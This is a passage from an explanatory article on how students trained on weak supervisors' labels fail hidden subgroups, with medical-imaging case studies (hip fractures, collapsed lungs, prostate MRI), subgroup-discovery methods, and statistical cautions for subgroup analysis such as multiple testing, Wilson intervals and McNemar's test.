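| Waterbirds | Background | +7.0% | +21.1% |
| BFFHQ (faces) | Gender, when predicting age | +4.3% | +3.8% |
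| BG-COCO (cats and dogs) | Indoor or outdoor scene | +7.5% | +7.7% |
| ImageNet-9 (nine kinds of object) | Background | +11.7% | No defined worst group |

On Waterbirds, the method also beat the confidence term from the original weak-to-strong experiments, on both measures.

When the supervisor's training data was unbalanced, the student's most confident cases came almost entirely from the majority group, birds on matching backgrounds, and nearly all had correct labels. The second round therefore helped the minority partly by leaving out its mislabelled photos. This works if the student can apply what it learns from the majority to the minority. If the minority needed a different rule, leaving out its photos would give the student no way to learn it.

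There is less evidence about language models. *Generalizing Trust* (2025) tested a supervisor with 14 million parameters and a student with 410 million. The student was more robust than its supervisor to unfamiliar and deliberately misleading inputs, but it showed a similar gain in fairness only when the researchers added a penalty for unfairness to the training of both models.

### Supervisors on unfamiliar data

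A supervisor may also have to label a kind of data it has never seen, such as scans from a new machine. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained small image models on ordinary ImageNet photos and had them label photos with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, frost and noise. They then trained the student on these labels and tested it on photos with the same corruption. The student was less accurate than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 kinds.

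That count averages two versions of the experiment. The student fell behind on six kinds of corruption in one and 14 in the other. Most of the losses were small, and in ten of the 11 cases the supervisor was right less than 20% of the time. The worst case was photos blurred as if through rough glass, where accuracy in the second version fell from 9.6% to 7.8%, while a reference-trained model reached 31.8%. On brightened photos, where the supervisor was right about 41% of the time, the student gained three points.

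More natural changes in the data produced mixed results:

| Unfamiliar data | Supervisor | Student | Reference-trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wildlife photos from new camera locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images from a different period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% |

Only the satellite student fell below its supervisor, but all three students recovered very little of the gap that better labels would have closed. On ordinary ImageNet, the same kind of student recovered about 60% of that gap. In all seven of the team's comparisons on unfamiliar text, plain weak-to-strong training beat the supervisor, sometimes by less than a point.

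Jeon and colleagues propose using several supervisors and letting the student learn how much weight to give each. The student starts with cases where all the supervisors agree. With three supervisors, this method raised average accuracy on the three image tasks from 46.8% to 51.5%. The student still did worse than a single supervisor on frosted photos and photos blurred as if through glass. The supervisors differed only in the random choices made during training. If they share a systematic error, the cases they agree on will include it.

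### Who bears the loss, and what prevention costs

In an average, one person's gain can offset another's loss. Averaging is fairly harmless when the same person has both the gain and the loss, as when someone sorting holiday photos gets worse labels for one breed of dog and better ones for everything else. But when the groups are made up of people, those who lose get nothing from the others' gains.

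The choice between the students also depends on how much harm a mistake does in each group. Compared with Student B, Student A gets 40 more cases right in the three larger groups and 40 fewer in intensive care. If missing an enlarged heart is even slightly more dangerous for a patient in intensive care, Student B is the better choice. But a hospital where a specialist rereads every intensive-care X-ray might reasonably prefer Student A.

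Whether a group's result counts as a loss also depends on what else the developer could have done. In distillation, the developer usually has the dataset's labels, so a group that does worse than it would if the student were trained on those labels has suffered an avoidable loss. When the supervisor is weak and no better labels are available, the realistic alternative may be to use the supervisor itself. A group whose accuracy stays at the supervisor's level has then lost nothing, though it has not shared in the improvement.

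Preventing the loss can be possible without lowering average accuracy. Lukasik and colleagues gave each class its own α, based on how much probability the supervisor gave to the right answer on held-out examples. On the unbalanced CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy on the ten worst classes from 0.9% to 4.2% and average accuracy from 45.4% to 48.6%. On ImageNet, it improved both scores slightly, but accuracy on the ten worst classes remained just below its level without distillation.

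Wang and colleagues aimed directly at the worst class. Their *robust* training repeatedly measures the loss on each class and gives more weight to the classes with the highest losses. They applied it to the supervisor, the student or both:

| Robust training for | CIFAR-10: average | CIFAR-10: worst class | TinyImageNet: average | TinyImageNet: worst class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 94.3% | 87.7% | 59.7% | 4.2% |
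| Supervisor | 94.1% | 90.1% | 56.6% | 10.5% |
| Student | 92.5% | 90.9% | 47.8% | 17.8% |
| Both | 89.6% | 85.1% | 39.5% | 6.0% |

On CIFAR-10, robust training for the supervisor alone raised worst-class accuracy by 2.5 points and lowered average accuracy by only 0.3. On TinyImageNet, robust training for the student raised worst-class accuracy by 13.5 points but lowered the average by 11.9. In 10,000 photos spread evenly over the 200 classes, that means about seven more right answers in the worst class and nearly 1,200 fewer overall. Other weak classes may have gained too, but few developers would accept such a large drop in average accuracy for photo labels.

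Applying robust training to both models lowered average accuracy on both datasets, and on CIFAR-10 it lowered even the worst class's accuracy. In this version, the supervisor's labels also determined which classes got more weight. When Wang and colleagues used true labels to set the weights, with both models trained robustly, accuracy on the worst TinyImageNet class reached 16.2%.

Most remedies also depend on choosing the right groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) compares several ways of dividing the same data and finds that, with some of them, applying a remedy leaves larger differences between groups than applying none. Dividing the data by the group a developer wants to protect did not always protect that group best.

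Methods that train without group labels often still need them to choose settings. One such method, JTT, trains a model twice and gives extra weight the second time to the cases it got wrong the first time. *SAGE* (2026) reports JTT's results on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. Worst-group accuracy was 81.1% when the data used to choose settings had group labels and 40.6% when it didn't, while average accuracy was 88.0% in both cases.

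## Hidden subgroups in medical imaging

The invented hospital had recorded which intensive-care X-rays showed a chest drain, so it could see that Student A failed on them. Medical datasets often lack such records. An image may come with a diagnosis and the patient's age and sex, but nothing about how severe the disease was or what equipment was in view.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *hidden stratification* for the problem of important subgroups that a dataset's labels do not record. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers both solid and hazier tumours, whether near the centre of the lung or at its edge. A model can be poor at finding the rarer kinds with little effect on its average score. Serious diseases tend to be rarer than mild ones, so the cases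 it misses may be the most dangerous.

The researchers suspect four causes:

- **Rarity:** the model has few examples of the subgroup to learn from.
- **Poor labels:** the labels are wrong more often in the subgroup than elsewhere.
- **Subtle signs:** the disease is harder to see in these images.
- **Misleading cues:** something else in the image usually accompanies the diagnosis, and the model relies on it.

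Of these reasons, only poor labels are a fault in the supervision. A model can fail on a subgroup for any of the others even if every label is correct.

### Labelling finer categories in advance

One way to find weak subgroups is to list possible subgroups before testing and have specialists sort the test cases into them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this *schema completion*. Only the test set needs subgroup labels, so the specialists have far fewer images to label.

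They tried it on a network that detects hip fractures in X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. The network seemed almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.994 (1 would be perfect). A radiologist sorted 643 fractures by position and severity:

| Fractures | Number | Share the network found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 643 | 98.1% |
| Pertrochanteric (the most common position) | 319 | 99.7% |
| Cervical (through the neck of the thigh bone) | 81 | 91.1% |
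| Subtrochanteric (the rarest position) | 29 | 95.7% |
| Severely displaced | 228 | 99.6% |
| Subtle | 38 | 90.0% |

Only the cervical and subtle fractures had significantly worse results than the whole set. Based on the percentages, the network missed about 12 fractures, about seven of them cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the total. Rarity can't fully explain this, because the network did better on subtrochanteric fractures, which were even rarer. But there were only 29 of those, so one more miss would have noticeably changed the result.

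The network may simply have had difficulty detecting the subtle fractures. *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* describes similar mistakes in children. Its model missed five fractures in an external test, most of them subtle or with the bone still in place. Human readers also overlooked fractures with little displacement, so the model's misses look more like a shared difficulty than copied errors.

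Limb X-rays are a better candidate for a case where a model copied errors in its labels. The MURA dataset labels each case only as normal or abnormal, and a radiologist had previously checked the labels and recorded the type of abnormality. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network on 13,942 cases with the original labels and tested it on another 714. Its AUROC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for cases with metal hardware and only 0.76 for cases with degenerative joint disease, even though hardware was the rarest of the three subgroups the radiologist had recorded and joint disease was the most common.

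The original labels marked 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, compared with 92% of the fractures. The researchers suspect that radiologists often leave out findings they consider unimportant. They think this failure is unlikely to harm patients, because degenerative disease is rarely urgent.

The labels missed only 40% of the degenerative cases, so a student would learn to call these cases normal only in subgroups where the labels missed more than half, perhaps joints with mild wear. Radiologists who leave out minor findings would produce that pattern. But mild wear is also harder to see, so an AUROC of 0.76 can't show whether the network copied the omissions or would have missed the same cases anyway.

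Poor labels and subtle signs often occur together. In Rafferty and Rajan's study, the two radiologists disagreed about 47 chest X-ray labels. In 40 of these cases, one accepted the label and the other either saw nothing abnormal or couldn't make out the disease.

Schema completion would allow a professional body to agree on a list of subgroups that every developer must report. However, the list would omit any subgroup that nobody had thought of, and labelling every combination of severity, position, age and equipment would take too long. New diseases and treatments would also make any list out of date.

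### Reviewing the errors

In *error auditing*, an expert looks for common features among a model's mistakes. This takes less work than labelling every subgroup, and it can reveal a subgroup nobody expected.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues audited a network trained to detect pneumothorax (collapsed lung), among other tasks, on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the network missed had no chest drain, the usual treatment. The network therefore seemed to be relying on evidence that a doctor had already made the diagnosis. To check, the radiologist recorded whether each collapsed lung in the test set had a drain.

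| Collapsed lungs | Share of cases | AUROC | Share of the network's positive answers that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 | 60% |
| All | 100% | 0.87 | not reported |

A program that only looked for drains would find 80% of these collapsed lungs and none of the untreated ones. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless, so the overall AUROC of 0.87 is a poor measure of how useful the network would be to a doctor.

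An audit depends on the expert spotting a pattern in the model's mistakes, and a rare subgroup may produce too few mistakes for anyone to notice one. If the test labels come from the model's own supervisor, the expert never sees the copied mistakes. The drain problem was discovered because the labels recorded many of the untreated cases that the network missed.

### Clustering

A computer can also search for subgroups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used *k-means clustering*, which divides cases into a chosen number of groups with similar features. The features came from inside the network under test, just before its final output. For each diagnosis, they tried between two and five clusters, then picked a pair with very different error rates.

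| Subgroup | Share of the high-error cluster | Share of the low-error cluster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collapsed lungs with a chest drain | 17% | 84% |
| Abnormal limbs with metal hardware | 29% | 26% |
| Abnormal limbs with degenerative disease | 12% | 8% |

Anyone comparing the two chest X-ray clusters would probably have noticed the drains. They would have learned almost nothing from the limb X-ray clusters, even though the network did much worse on degenerative disease. Clustering can find a subgroup only if the features separate it from other cases, and someone still has to look at the images and work out what they have in common. Like an audit, clustering can also miss copied errors when the test uses the supervisor's labels as the correct answers.

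### Copied error or shortcut?

The limb and chest X-ray failures may need different remedies. The supervisor's labels for degenerative disease were poor, so the network may have learned to repeat their omissions. But it could have learned its shortcut for collapsed lungs from correct labels, because most patients with a collapsed lung had a drain. A hidden failure therefore isn't necessarily a copied error, and better labels won't necessarily fix it.

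Errors in the same subgroup may have more than one cause. Reports might mention a collapsed lung less reliably when the patient has no drain, and a small untreated collapse can be hard to see. To separate the causes, a researcher could train new copies of the network, changing one thing at a time, and test them all on images of untreated collapsed lungs that have reference labels.

| Main cause of the failure | Result of correcting the training labels | Result of making drains equally common with and without a collapsed lung |
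| --- | --- | --- |
| Copied label errors | Improvement | Little change |
| Shortcut | Little change | Improvement |
| Signs too subtle to see | Little change | Little change |

In the second experiment, the number of untreated cases should stay the same. Otherwise, an improvement could come from more training examples.

For the limb X-rays, the first experiment would be enough to identify the cause. If a copy of the model trained on the radiologist's corrected labels did much better on degenerative disease, that would show the original labels had caused the poor performance. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did not run either experiment, so copying remains a plausible explanation for the limb result, and a shortcut remains the most likely explanation for the drain result.

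An easier check is to edit the drain out of an image and see whether the network's output changes. A change would show that the network relies on drains, but not whether the labels were also wrong.

*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) responds to a finding that chest X-ray models miss disease more often in some groups of patients. It argues that bias in a model can't be separated from bias in its dataset when the labels are biased and noisy.

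In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), a radiologist read reports that a program had labelled "No Finding" and agreed with the label only 64.1% of the time. The error rate varied between groups of patients, and this variation correlated with differences in the models' performance. The models may have copied the program's errors, or they may have given correct answers that were marked wrong because the test labels were faulty.

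### Automatic subgroup discovery

The characteristics that hospitals record may not be the ones associated with a model's errors. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found no significant association between the abnormalities that a mammography model missed and either race or breast density. It did find a significant association with architectural distortion, a disturbance in the pattern of breast tissue, often without an obvious lump. This association remained after the researchers accounted for density, race and age.

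Several later methods look for such subgroups automatically. One of the best known, Domino (2022), uses a separate model, trained to match images with text, to turn each image into a list of numbers. It then clusters the images using these numbers, their labels and the tested model's answers, so that each cluster tends to contain similar images with similar errors. Researchers call these clusters *slices*.

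In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) applied a simplified version to a network that detects enlarged hearts. They used 223,228 chest X-rays from an extended version of CheXpert with unusually detailed records, keeping 22,281 for testing. The network's accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across 17 recorded subgroups, such as age bands and camera positions, and from 61% to 92% across 15 discovered subgroups. In one group, associated with men of high body weight, the network detected only 10% of the enlarged hearts.

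The comparison exaggerates the advantage of automatic discovery because the method forms its groups partly from the network's predictions. Any group of cases with the same prediction will show high accuracy for that class and low accuracy for the other. In the worst group, the network labeled almost every heart "enlarged", so it was right about 98% of the enlarged hearts but only 2% of the others.

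The labels can also be wrong, because they come from radiologists' reports, which often leave out enlarged hearts. In about 38% of the worst group's cases, the network classified the heart as enlarged but the image was not labeled that way. The network may have been right in some of these cases, but confirming that would require fresh readings of the images.

Recorded details explained only some of the discovered groups. Two groups with similar recorded characteristics differed by six points in accuracy, and another two differed by 24 points in the share of enlarged hearts found. When the researchers described the images with a model trained on biomedical data instead of everyday pictures, they got different groups, including one of older patients that they had not found in the first search.

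Another group contained many patients with pacemakers. Bissoto and colleagues retrained the network to do better on that group, without labels for which images showed a pacemaker. On the 200 test images with pacemaker annotations, balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to patients with and without an enlarged heart, rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. The gain is encouraging, but with so few images it could be due to chance.

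### Tests with planted failures

Nobody knows all of a real model's weak subgroups, so researchers also test methods for finding them on failures they have created. Bissoto and colleagues added a hospital tag and bright vertical lines to X-rays, making each mark more common in images of enlarged hearts. Their method separated the images by all four combinations of marks. Dividing the images by only one mark, as a developer unaware of the other would, missed much of the difference in accuracy.

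In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) created three kinds of failure in networks for reading chest X-rays. They trained each network on 1,000 images, tested it on 300, and repeated the process 100 times. Their version of Domino could use the radiologists' reports and the scanner's records as well as the images. The table shows how many of the ten most typical cases in the best slice belonged to the planted subgroup, compared with the subgroup's share of all the network's errors.

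| Planted failure | Share of all errors | Slice from images alone | Best slice from any combination of data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading cue: tubes and other devices | 47% | 57% | 64% |
| Rare subgroup: side views | 30% | 62% | 91% |
| Wrong labels: 30% of positive front views | 67% | 67% | 74% |

Wrong labels were the hardest failure to isolate, and only three of the seven combinations of data did better than listing the errors. The researchers attribute this to the small size of the planted subgroup, which made up 20% of the test. Raising its share to 30% improved the results for every combination.

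These figures are optimistic because the researchers picked the best of up to five slices by checking which one matched the planted subgroup. An auditor who didn't know the subgroup couldn't do this. The researchers also planted the wrong labels only in the training data. The method would have even less information to work with if the test labels contained the same mistakes.

The reports did provide useful clues. In the wrong-label experiment, the word "portable" kept turning up in reports on the misclassified images. X-rays from portable machines are usually front views, so the word was indirectly related to the planted fault.

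### Can people use what these methods find?

Someone has to work out what the images in a slice have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could do this correctly, using everyday photographs and a network that detects objects such as trains and broccoli. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 sets of 20 photographs and described the kind of picture they thought the network did badly on.

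The researchers then found other photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of the object in general. They had enough matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
| --- | --- |
| Domino | 73% |
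| PlaneSpot, another discovery method | 49% |
| Random selection of the network's errors | 35% |

Only Domino's advantage over random selection was statistically significant. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the descriptions were wrong. A company that acted on a wrong description might collect new data to fix a problem it didn't have.

Descriptions that fitted most of the photographs in a slice were no more likely to be correct. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all slices from the two discovery methods. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the methods look for errors. A slice might consist mostly of snowy scenes that the network got wrong, even though the network handles most other snowy scenes correctly.

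Three students described each slice, and all three descriptions were equivalent only 25% of the time. Radiologists might do better with X-rays because they know what to look for, but differences between medical images can be much harder to see than broccoli on a pizza. Either way, a slice's description needs checking on new images before anyone relies on it.

### Missing records and image frequencies

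Two studies from 2026 try to find weak subgroups without relying on complete hospital records. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, present a method called CAPRA, which estimates the missing details from the images:

1. Separate networks guess details such as the patient's age band or the quality of the image.
2. A small set of images with real records shows how reliable the guesses are, and CAPRA adjusts their probabilities accordingly.
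3. CAPRA estimates the main model's error rate for each age band, level of quality and so on.
4. In retraining, it gives extra weight to cases that probably belong to a high-error group, as long as the guesses about that characteristic are reliable.

The researchers also passed CAPRA's groups to five existing methods for protecting weak subgroups, and tested each on retinal photographs, skin lesions and chest X-rays. Worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Balanced accuracy rose in 11. Some of the largest gains were over a method that had done very badly without CAPRA, so it is fairer to look at the best existing method for each kind of image:

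| Images | Best existing method | Its worst-group accuracy | With CAPRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retinal photographs | DPE | 66.9% | 79.0% |
| Skin lesions | DPE | 39.1% | 49.4% |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | DFR | 77.7% | 74.5% |

CAPRA made the best chest X-ray method worse and also lowered its balanced accuracy from 89.5% to 81.0%. Li and colleagues suggest that this method had already dealt with the main subgroups.

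The subgroups with the largest differences also varied by image type. Balanced accuracy differed by 18.2 points between age bands for retinal photographs and by 50.3 points between parts of the body for skin lesions. CAPRA removes much of the work of schema completion but shares its main limitation, because it can reveal such differences only for characteristics that somebody chose in advance.

In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), of the medical AI company AZmed, group images without choosing characteristics to group them by. They use a Fourier transform to split each X-ray into patterns of different fineness. A blurred image has little fine detail, for example, while a grainy one has a lot. They average the strength of the patterns at each level of fineness, then cluster images whose averages follow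 a similar curve. They pool clusters of fewer than ten images into one outlier group.

Researchers trained networks on CheXpert images to recognise three conditions, with 39,000 images for each, and tested them on three other collections. For fluid around the lungs in the NIH collection, the outlier group had an AUROC of 0.645. Dividing the same images by age, sex or direction of view gave groups with AUROCs between 0.824 and 0.863, so none of the recorded characteristics would have revealed this weakness.

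The outliers had a lower AUROC than the whole test set in seven of the nine combinations of condition and collection. In the other two, both from the Spanish collection PadChest, their AUROC was higher. On new CheXpert images, the outliers did not differ markedly from the rest. An unusual frequency pattern is therefore a reason to check a case, but not a reliable sign that the network will be wrong.

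The outliers may be unusual in different ways, so they are also not a subgroup in the ordinary sense. Halimi and colleagues looked at example images and found no obvious visual or demographic explanation for the results. Still, their other tests suggest the frequency patterns matter. Clusters based on these patterns varied more in AUROC than random groups with the same sizes and label mix, sometimes nearly twice as much.

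This approach has one advantage over Domino for finding copied errors: it groups images without using any labels or predictions, so the supervisor's mistakes can't affect the grouping. But each group's AUROC still depends on labels taken mostly from radiologists' reports.

### Radiologists' missed diagnoses

The most direct evidence that a model can learn to miss what radiologists miss comes from a study of prostate cancer. In *Bridging the gap between prostate radiology and pathology through machine learning*, Bhattacharya, Lim and colleagues (2021) trained the same networks on the same MRI scans with different labels. This is close to the first experiment proposed above for collapsed lungs.

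The MRI scans came from patients who later had their prostate removed. One set of labels came from outlines that radiologists had drawn around suspicious areas before the operation. The researchers kept only the outlines that contained cancer, which removed false alarms but left missed cancers unlabeled. For the other labels, a pathologist or a separate network marked the cancer on slices of the removed prostate, and software mapped the marks back onto the scans.

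The radiologists had missed a good deal of the cancer in the surgical test group. All 40 patients had cancer, but nine had no confirmed outline. The outlined cancers had about 75% of the volume of those the pathologist marked.

Bhattacharya and colleagues trained four kinds of network on 75 patients. They tested the networks on the 40 surgical patients, using the pathologist's labels, and on 160 patients with biopsy-confirmed cancer, using the radiologists' outlines. The figures are AUROCs, and the ranges cover three versions of the pathology labels.

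| Network | Surgical patients: trained on radiologists' labels | Surgical patients: trained on pathology labels | Biopsy patients: trained on radiologists' labels | Biopsy patients: trained on pathology labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPCNet | 0.87 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Branched U-Net | 0.77 | 0.82–0.89 | 0.82 | 0.75–0.78 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 0.88 | 0.86–0.91 | 0.81 | 0.79–0.81 |
| U-Net | 0.90 | 0.85–0.86 | 0.75 | 0.76–0.81 |

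Training SPCNet and the branched U-Net on the radiologists' labels made them worse at finding the cancers in the pathologist's labels, but better when tested against the radiologists' outlines. This is what one would expect if the models had copied the radiologists' errors. A developer with data from only the biopsy patients would have wrongly chosen the radiologists' labels.

The evidence is fairly weak. U-Net shows the opposite pattern, and the results for DeepLabv3+ are mixed. With only 40 surgical patients, differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance. The two test groups also differed in both patients and labels. In example scans, the network trained on radiologists' labels missed some cancers that the others found, but the researchers did not count how many of the radiologists' misses each network repeated.

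Other systems find some of what radiologists miss. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* cites a study by Plesner and colleagues in which an AI tool detected 99.1% of abnormal chest X-rays, compared with 72.3% for radiologists' reports. A tool that had copied most of the reports' omissions could not have done this. However, the tool was set up to identify X-rays that were safe to report as normal. That purpose favors flagging anything doubtful, which probably accounts for part of its lead.

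*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* describes a similar result for bleeding inside the skull. The algorithms flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed. A second radiologist found 16 of them but missed the other eight.

Both radiologists and all three algorithms classified 3,517 of the 3,902 scans as negative. The researchers reviewed only the other 385, so they couldn't count the bleeds that the radiologists and algorithms all missed.

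A new dataset could make such mistakes easier to find in chest X-rays. For *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), two consultant radiologists labeled 650 X-rays without seeing the reports, and separately labeled the reports without seeing the X-rays. A senior radiologist settled their disagreements about the images. Which models scored best depended on which set of labels was used, and for some diseases the best model on one set did badly on the other.

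The paired labels also show where a finding is visible in the image but missing from the report. Researchers could use those cases as a supervisor-error set for models trained on reports. They could then train the same models on labels taken from images and count how many of the omissions disappear.

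## How far subgroup results can be trusted

Dividing a test set into subgroups can reveal mistakes that an average hides, but each subgroup has fewer cases, so chance has more influence on its score. Medical researchers know this problem well from clinical trials. Doctors want to know which patients a treatment helps most, and they have sometimes acted on subgroup results that turned out to be wrong.

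### Aspirin and star signs

The standard warning comes from ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin in about 17,000 patients with suspected heart attacks. Within a month, 804 of the 8,587 patients in the aspirin group had died of vascular causes, compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 in the other group, a 23% reduction and far more than chance could plausibly produce. The editors of *The Lancet* also wanted to publish subgroup results. According to Testing Treatments' *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis*, the researchers agreed on condition that the first line of the table compared patients by star sign.

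Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, gives the numbers of deaths:

| Star sign | Aspirin | No aspirin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |
| All patients | 804 | 1,016 |

In one trial, aspirin seemed useless for patients born under Libra or Gemini but seemed to halve the death rate among Capricorns. Nobody would withhold aspirin from Geminis on this evidence, but Peto, who worked on the trial, argues that many subgroup findings doctors do believe are statistically no more reliable than this one.

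The researchers got this result by calculating aspirin's effect for all 12 astrological signs and then combining the signs for which it looked least effective. A search like that will usually find an apparent difference between groups, even if the drug works equally well for everyone.

### How much a few cases can show

On the invented test of 1,000 cases, Student A corrected none of its supervisor's 50 systematic errors. Its true correction rate on such cases could still be slightly above zero. If the true rate were *c*, the chance of failing on all *n* cases would be (1 − *c*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit:

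highest plausible correction rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Student A failed on all 50 cases, so we can be 95% confident that it corrects no more than about 5.8% of these errors. If the test had contained only five such cases and Student A had failed on all of them, the limit would be about 45%. A student that corrects almost half of these errors could plausibly fail on all five.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent. Intensive-care patients often have many X-rays, so 50 images from ten patients would carry less information than 50 images from 50 patients. The limit also applies only to this trained copy of the student, and another training run could produce a different result.

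For other rates, the textbook 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate)/*n*). This fails at the extremes: for 0 out of 50 its width is zero, as if there were no uncertainty at all. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026), which reports on patient groups as small as 25, uses the *Wilson interval* for this reason. It includes every true rate *p* that satisfies

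|observed rate − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The hip fracture network described earlier found about 34 of 38 subtle fractures, which gives a Wilson interval of 76% to 96% for its detection rate. Its rate for all fractures, 98.1%, is above that range, so the network is probably worse at detecting subtle ones. How much worse is much less certain, since it could be missing anywhere from 4% to 24% of subtle fractures, compared with 2% of all fractures.

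Even a large dataset can have very few cases in some subgroups when a developer combines characteristics. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) starts with 5,000 diabetes patients. Of these, 2,689 are women, 620 are women over 80, and six are Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of sex, age and ethnicity contain fewer than 25 patients.

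### False alarms and unlucky groups

A result is conventionally "significant at the 5% level" if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. This is fine for one test, but a developer who tests 20 subgroups on which the model performs equally well has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 groups and a threshold of 0.05, a result needs a *p*-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme by chance) of at most 0.0025. The *Holm correction* gives the same protection against false positives and detects slightly more real differences. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold. Both corrections still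 work when subgroups overlap.

Running fewer tests also helps. Comparing every pair among 20 groups would take 190 tests. *meval*, a free toolbox for analysing medical imaging models (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), instead compares each group once with its opposite. The opposite of "women under 25" is everyone who is neither a woman nor under 25, so the comparison leaves out women aged 25 or over and men under 25.

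Developers who report only the worst group's score can also make a student seem to have a weak spot when it is equally accurate in every group. Suppose a student's true accuracy is 91% in each of 20 groups, and each group has 50 test cases. The worst group will typically score about 83% and the best about 98%. With 500 cases in each group, the worst would still typically score between 88% and 89%.

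Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the common ways of summarising differences between groups all exaggerate them. For the variance of the groups' scores, the size of the exaggeration is known:

expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

In the example with 50 cases per group, the true variance is zero, but sampling alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about four points. Lum and colleagues subtract the sampling variance. They also correct for the extra noise from *bootstrapping*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new test sets from the existing cases. On a real income dataset, differences between groups were significant by the usual measures but not after these corrections.

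Ranking many subgroups has similar problems. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) compared two models that predict deaths in intensive care across 158 subgroups chosen in advance. The study ranked the subgroups by combining how differently the models performed in each one with how many of its patients died. The top-ranked group, heart patients aged 80 or over, had too few patients for a reliable conclusion.

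In nine groups, the difference between the models was clearly larger than a minimum set in advance. Eight of those groups consisted of heart patients, many of them the same people, so they aren't eight separate confirmations. The ranking also had almost no correlation (0.032) with the differences between the models on another part of the data. This is a good reason not to rely on the order, although it isn't a pure test of stability, because the ranking included death rates and the second measure did not.

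### Comparing two students

A comparison between two students is more precise when both answer the same cases. *McNemar's test* ignores the cases where both are right or both are wrong. If one student alone is right on *b* cases and the other alone on *c*, it calculates

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

If the students are equally good, this statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. With few cases, it is better to calculate directly how often fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly.

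Suppose one student scores 93% and another 91%, each on 1,000 cases. If they were tested on different cases, the difference would not be significant (*p* = 0.10). But if they were tested on the same cases and disagreed on only 30, with the better student right on 25 of those and the other right on 5, *p* is about 0.0003.

Students A and B have the same score on the whole test, so their disagreements split evenly and McNemar's test finds no difference. On the 50 systematic errors, Student B is right and Student A is wrong 40 times, and the reverse never happens. The probability of a split this uneven by chance is about two in a trillion. With only five systematic errors and a split of 4 to 0, it would be 12.5%. Even if every disagreement favors the same student, there must be at least six for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

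### Comparing two groups

To find out whether a student improved more in one group than in another, developers often test each group separately and compare the verdicts. This can give the wrong answer. Suppose a third student, Student C, takes the same test:

| | Outpatients | Emergency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 600 | 100 |
| Supervisor's mistakes corrected | 60 | 10 |
| Supervisor's right answers spoiled | 24 | 4 |
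| Gain over the supervisor | 6 points | 6 points |
| *p*-value | below 0.001 | 0.18 |

The gain is exactly the same size for outpatients and emergency patients, but it is statistically significant only for outpatients. The *p*-values differ only because there are more outpatients.

An *interaction test* examines the difference between the gains directly:

*z* = (gain in group 1 − gain in group 2) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

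SE is the standard error of each gain, which measures how much the gain would vary from sample to sample. A *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. For Student C, *z* is zero, but the data are still consistent with a true difference of about eight points in either direction, so they don't prove that the gains are equal.

An interaction test doesn't correct for searching through many subgroups. In ISIS-2, comparing aspirin's effect under Libra and Gemini with its effect under the other signs gives a *p*-value of roughly 0.02, assuming that each sign had equal numbers of patients with and without aspirin. But there are 66 ways to pick two signs out of 12, so a *p*-value this low could easily arise by chance for at least one pair.

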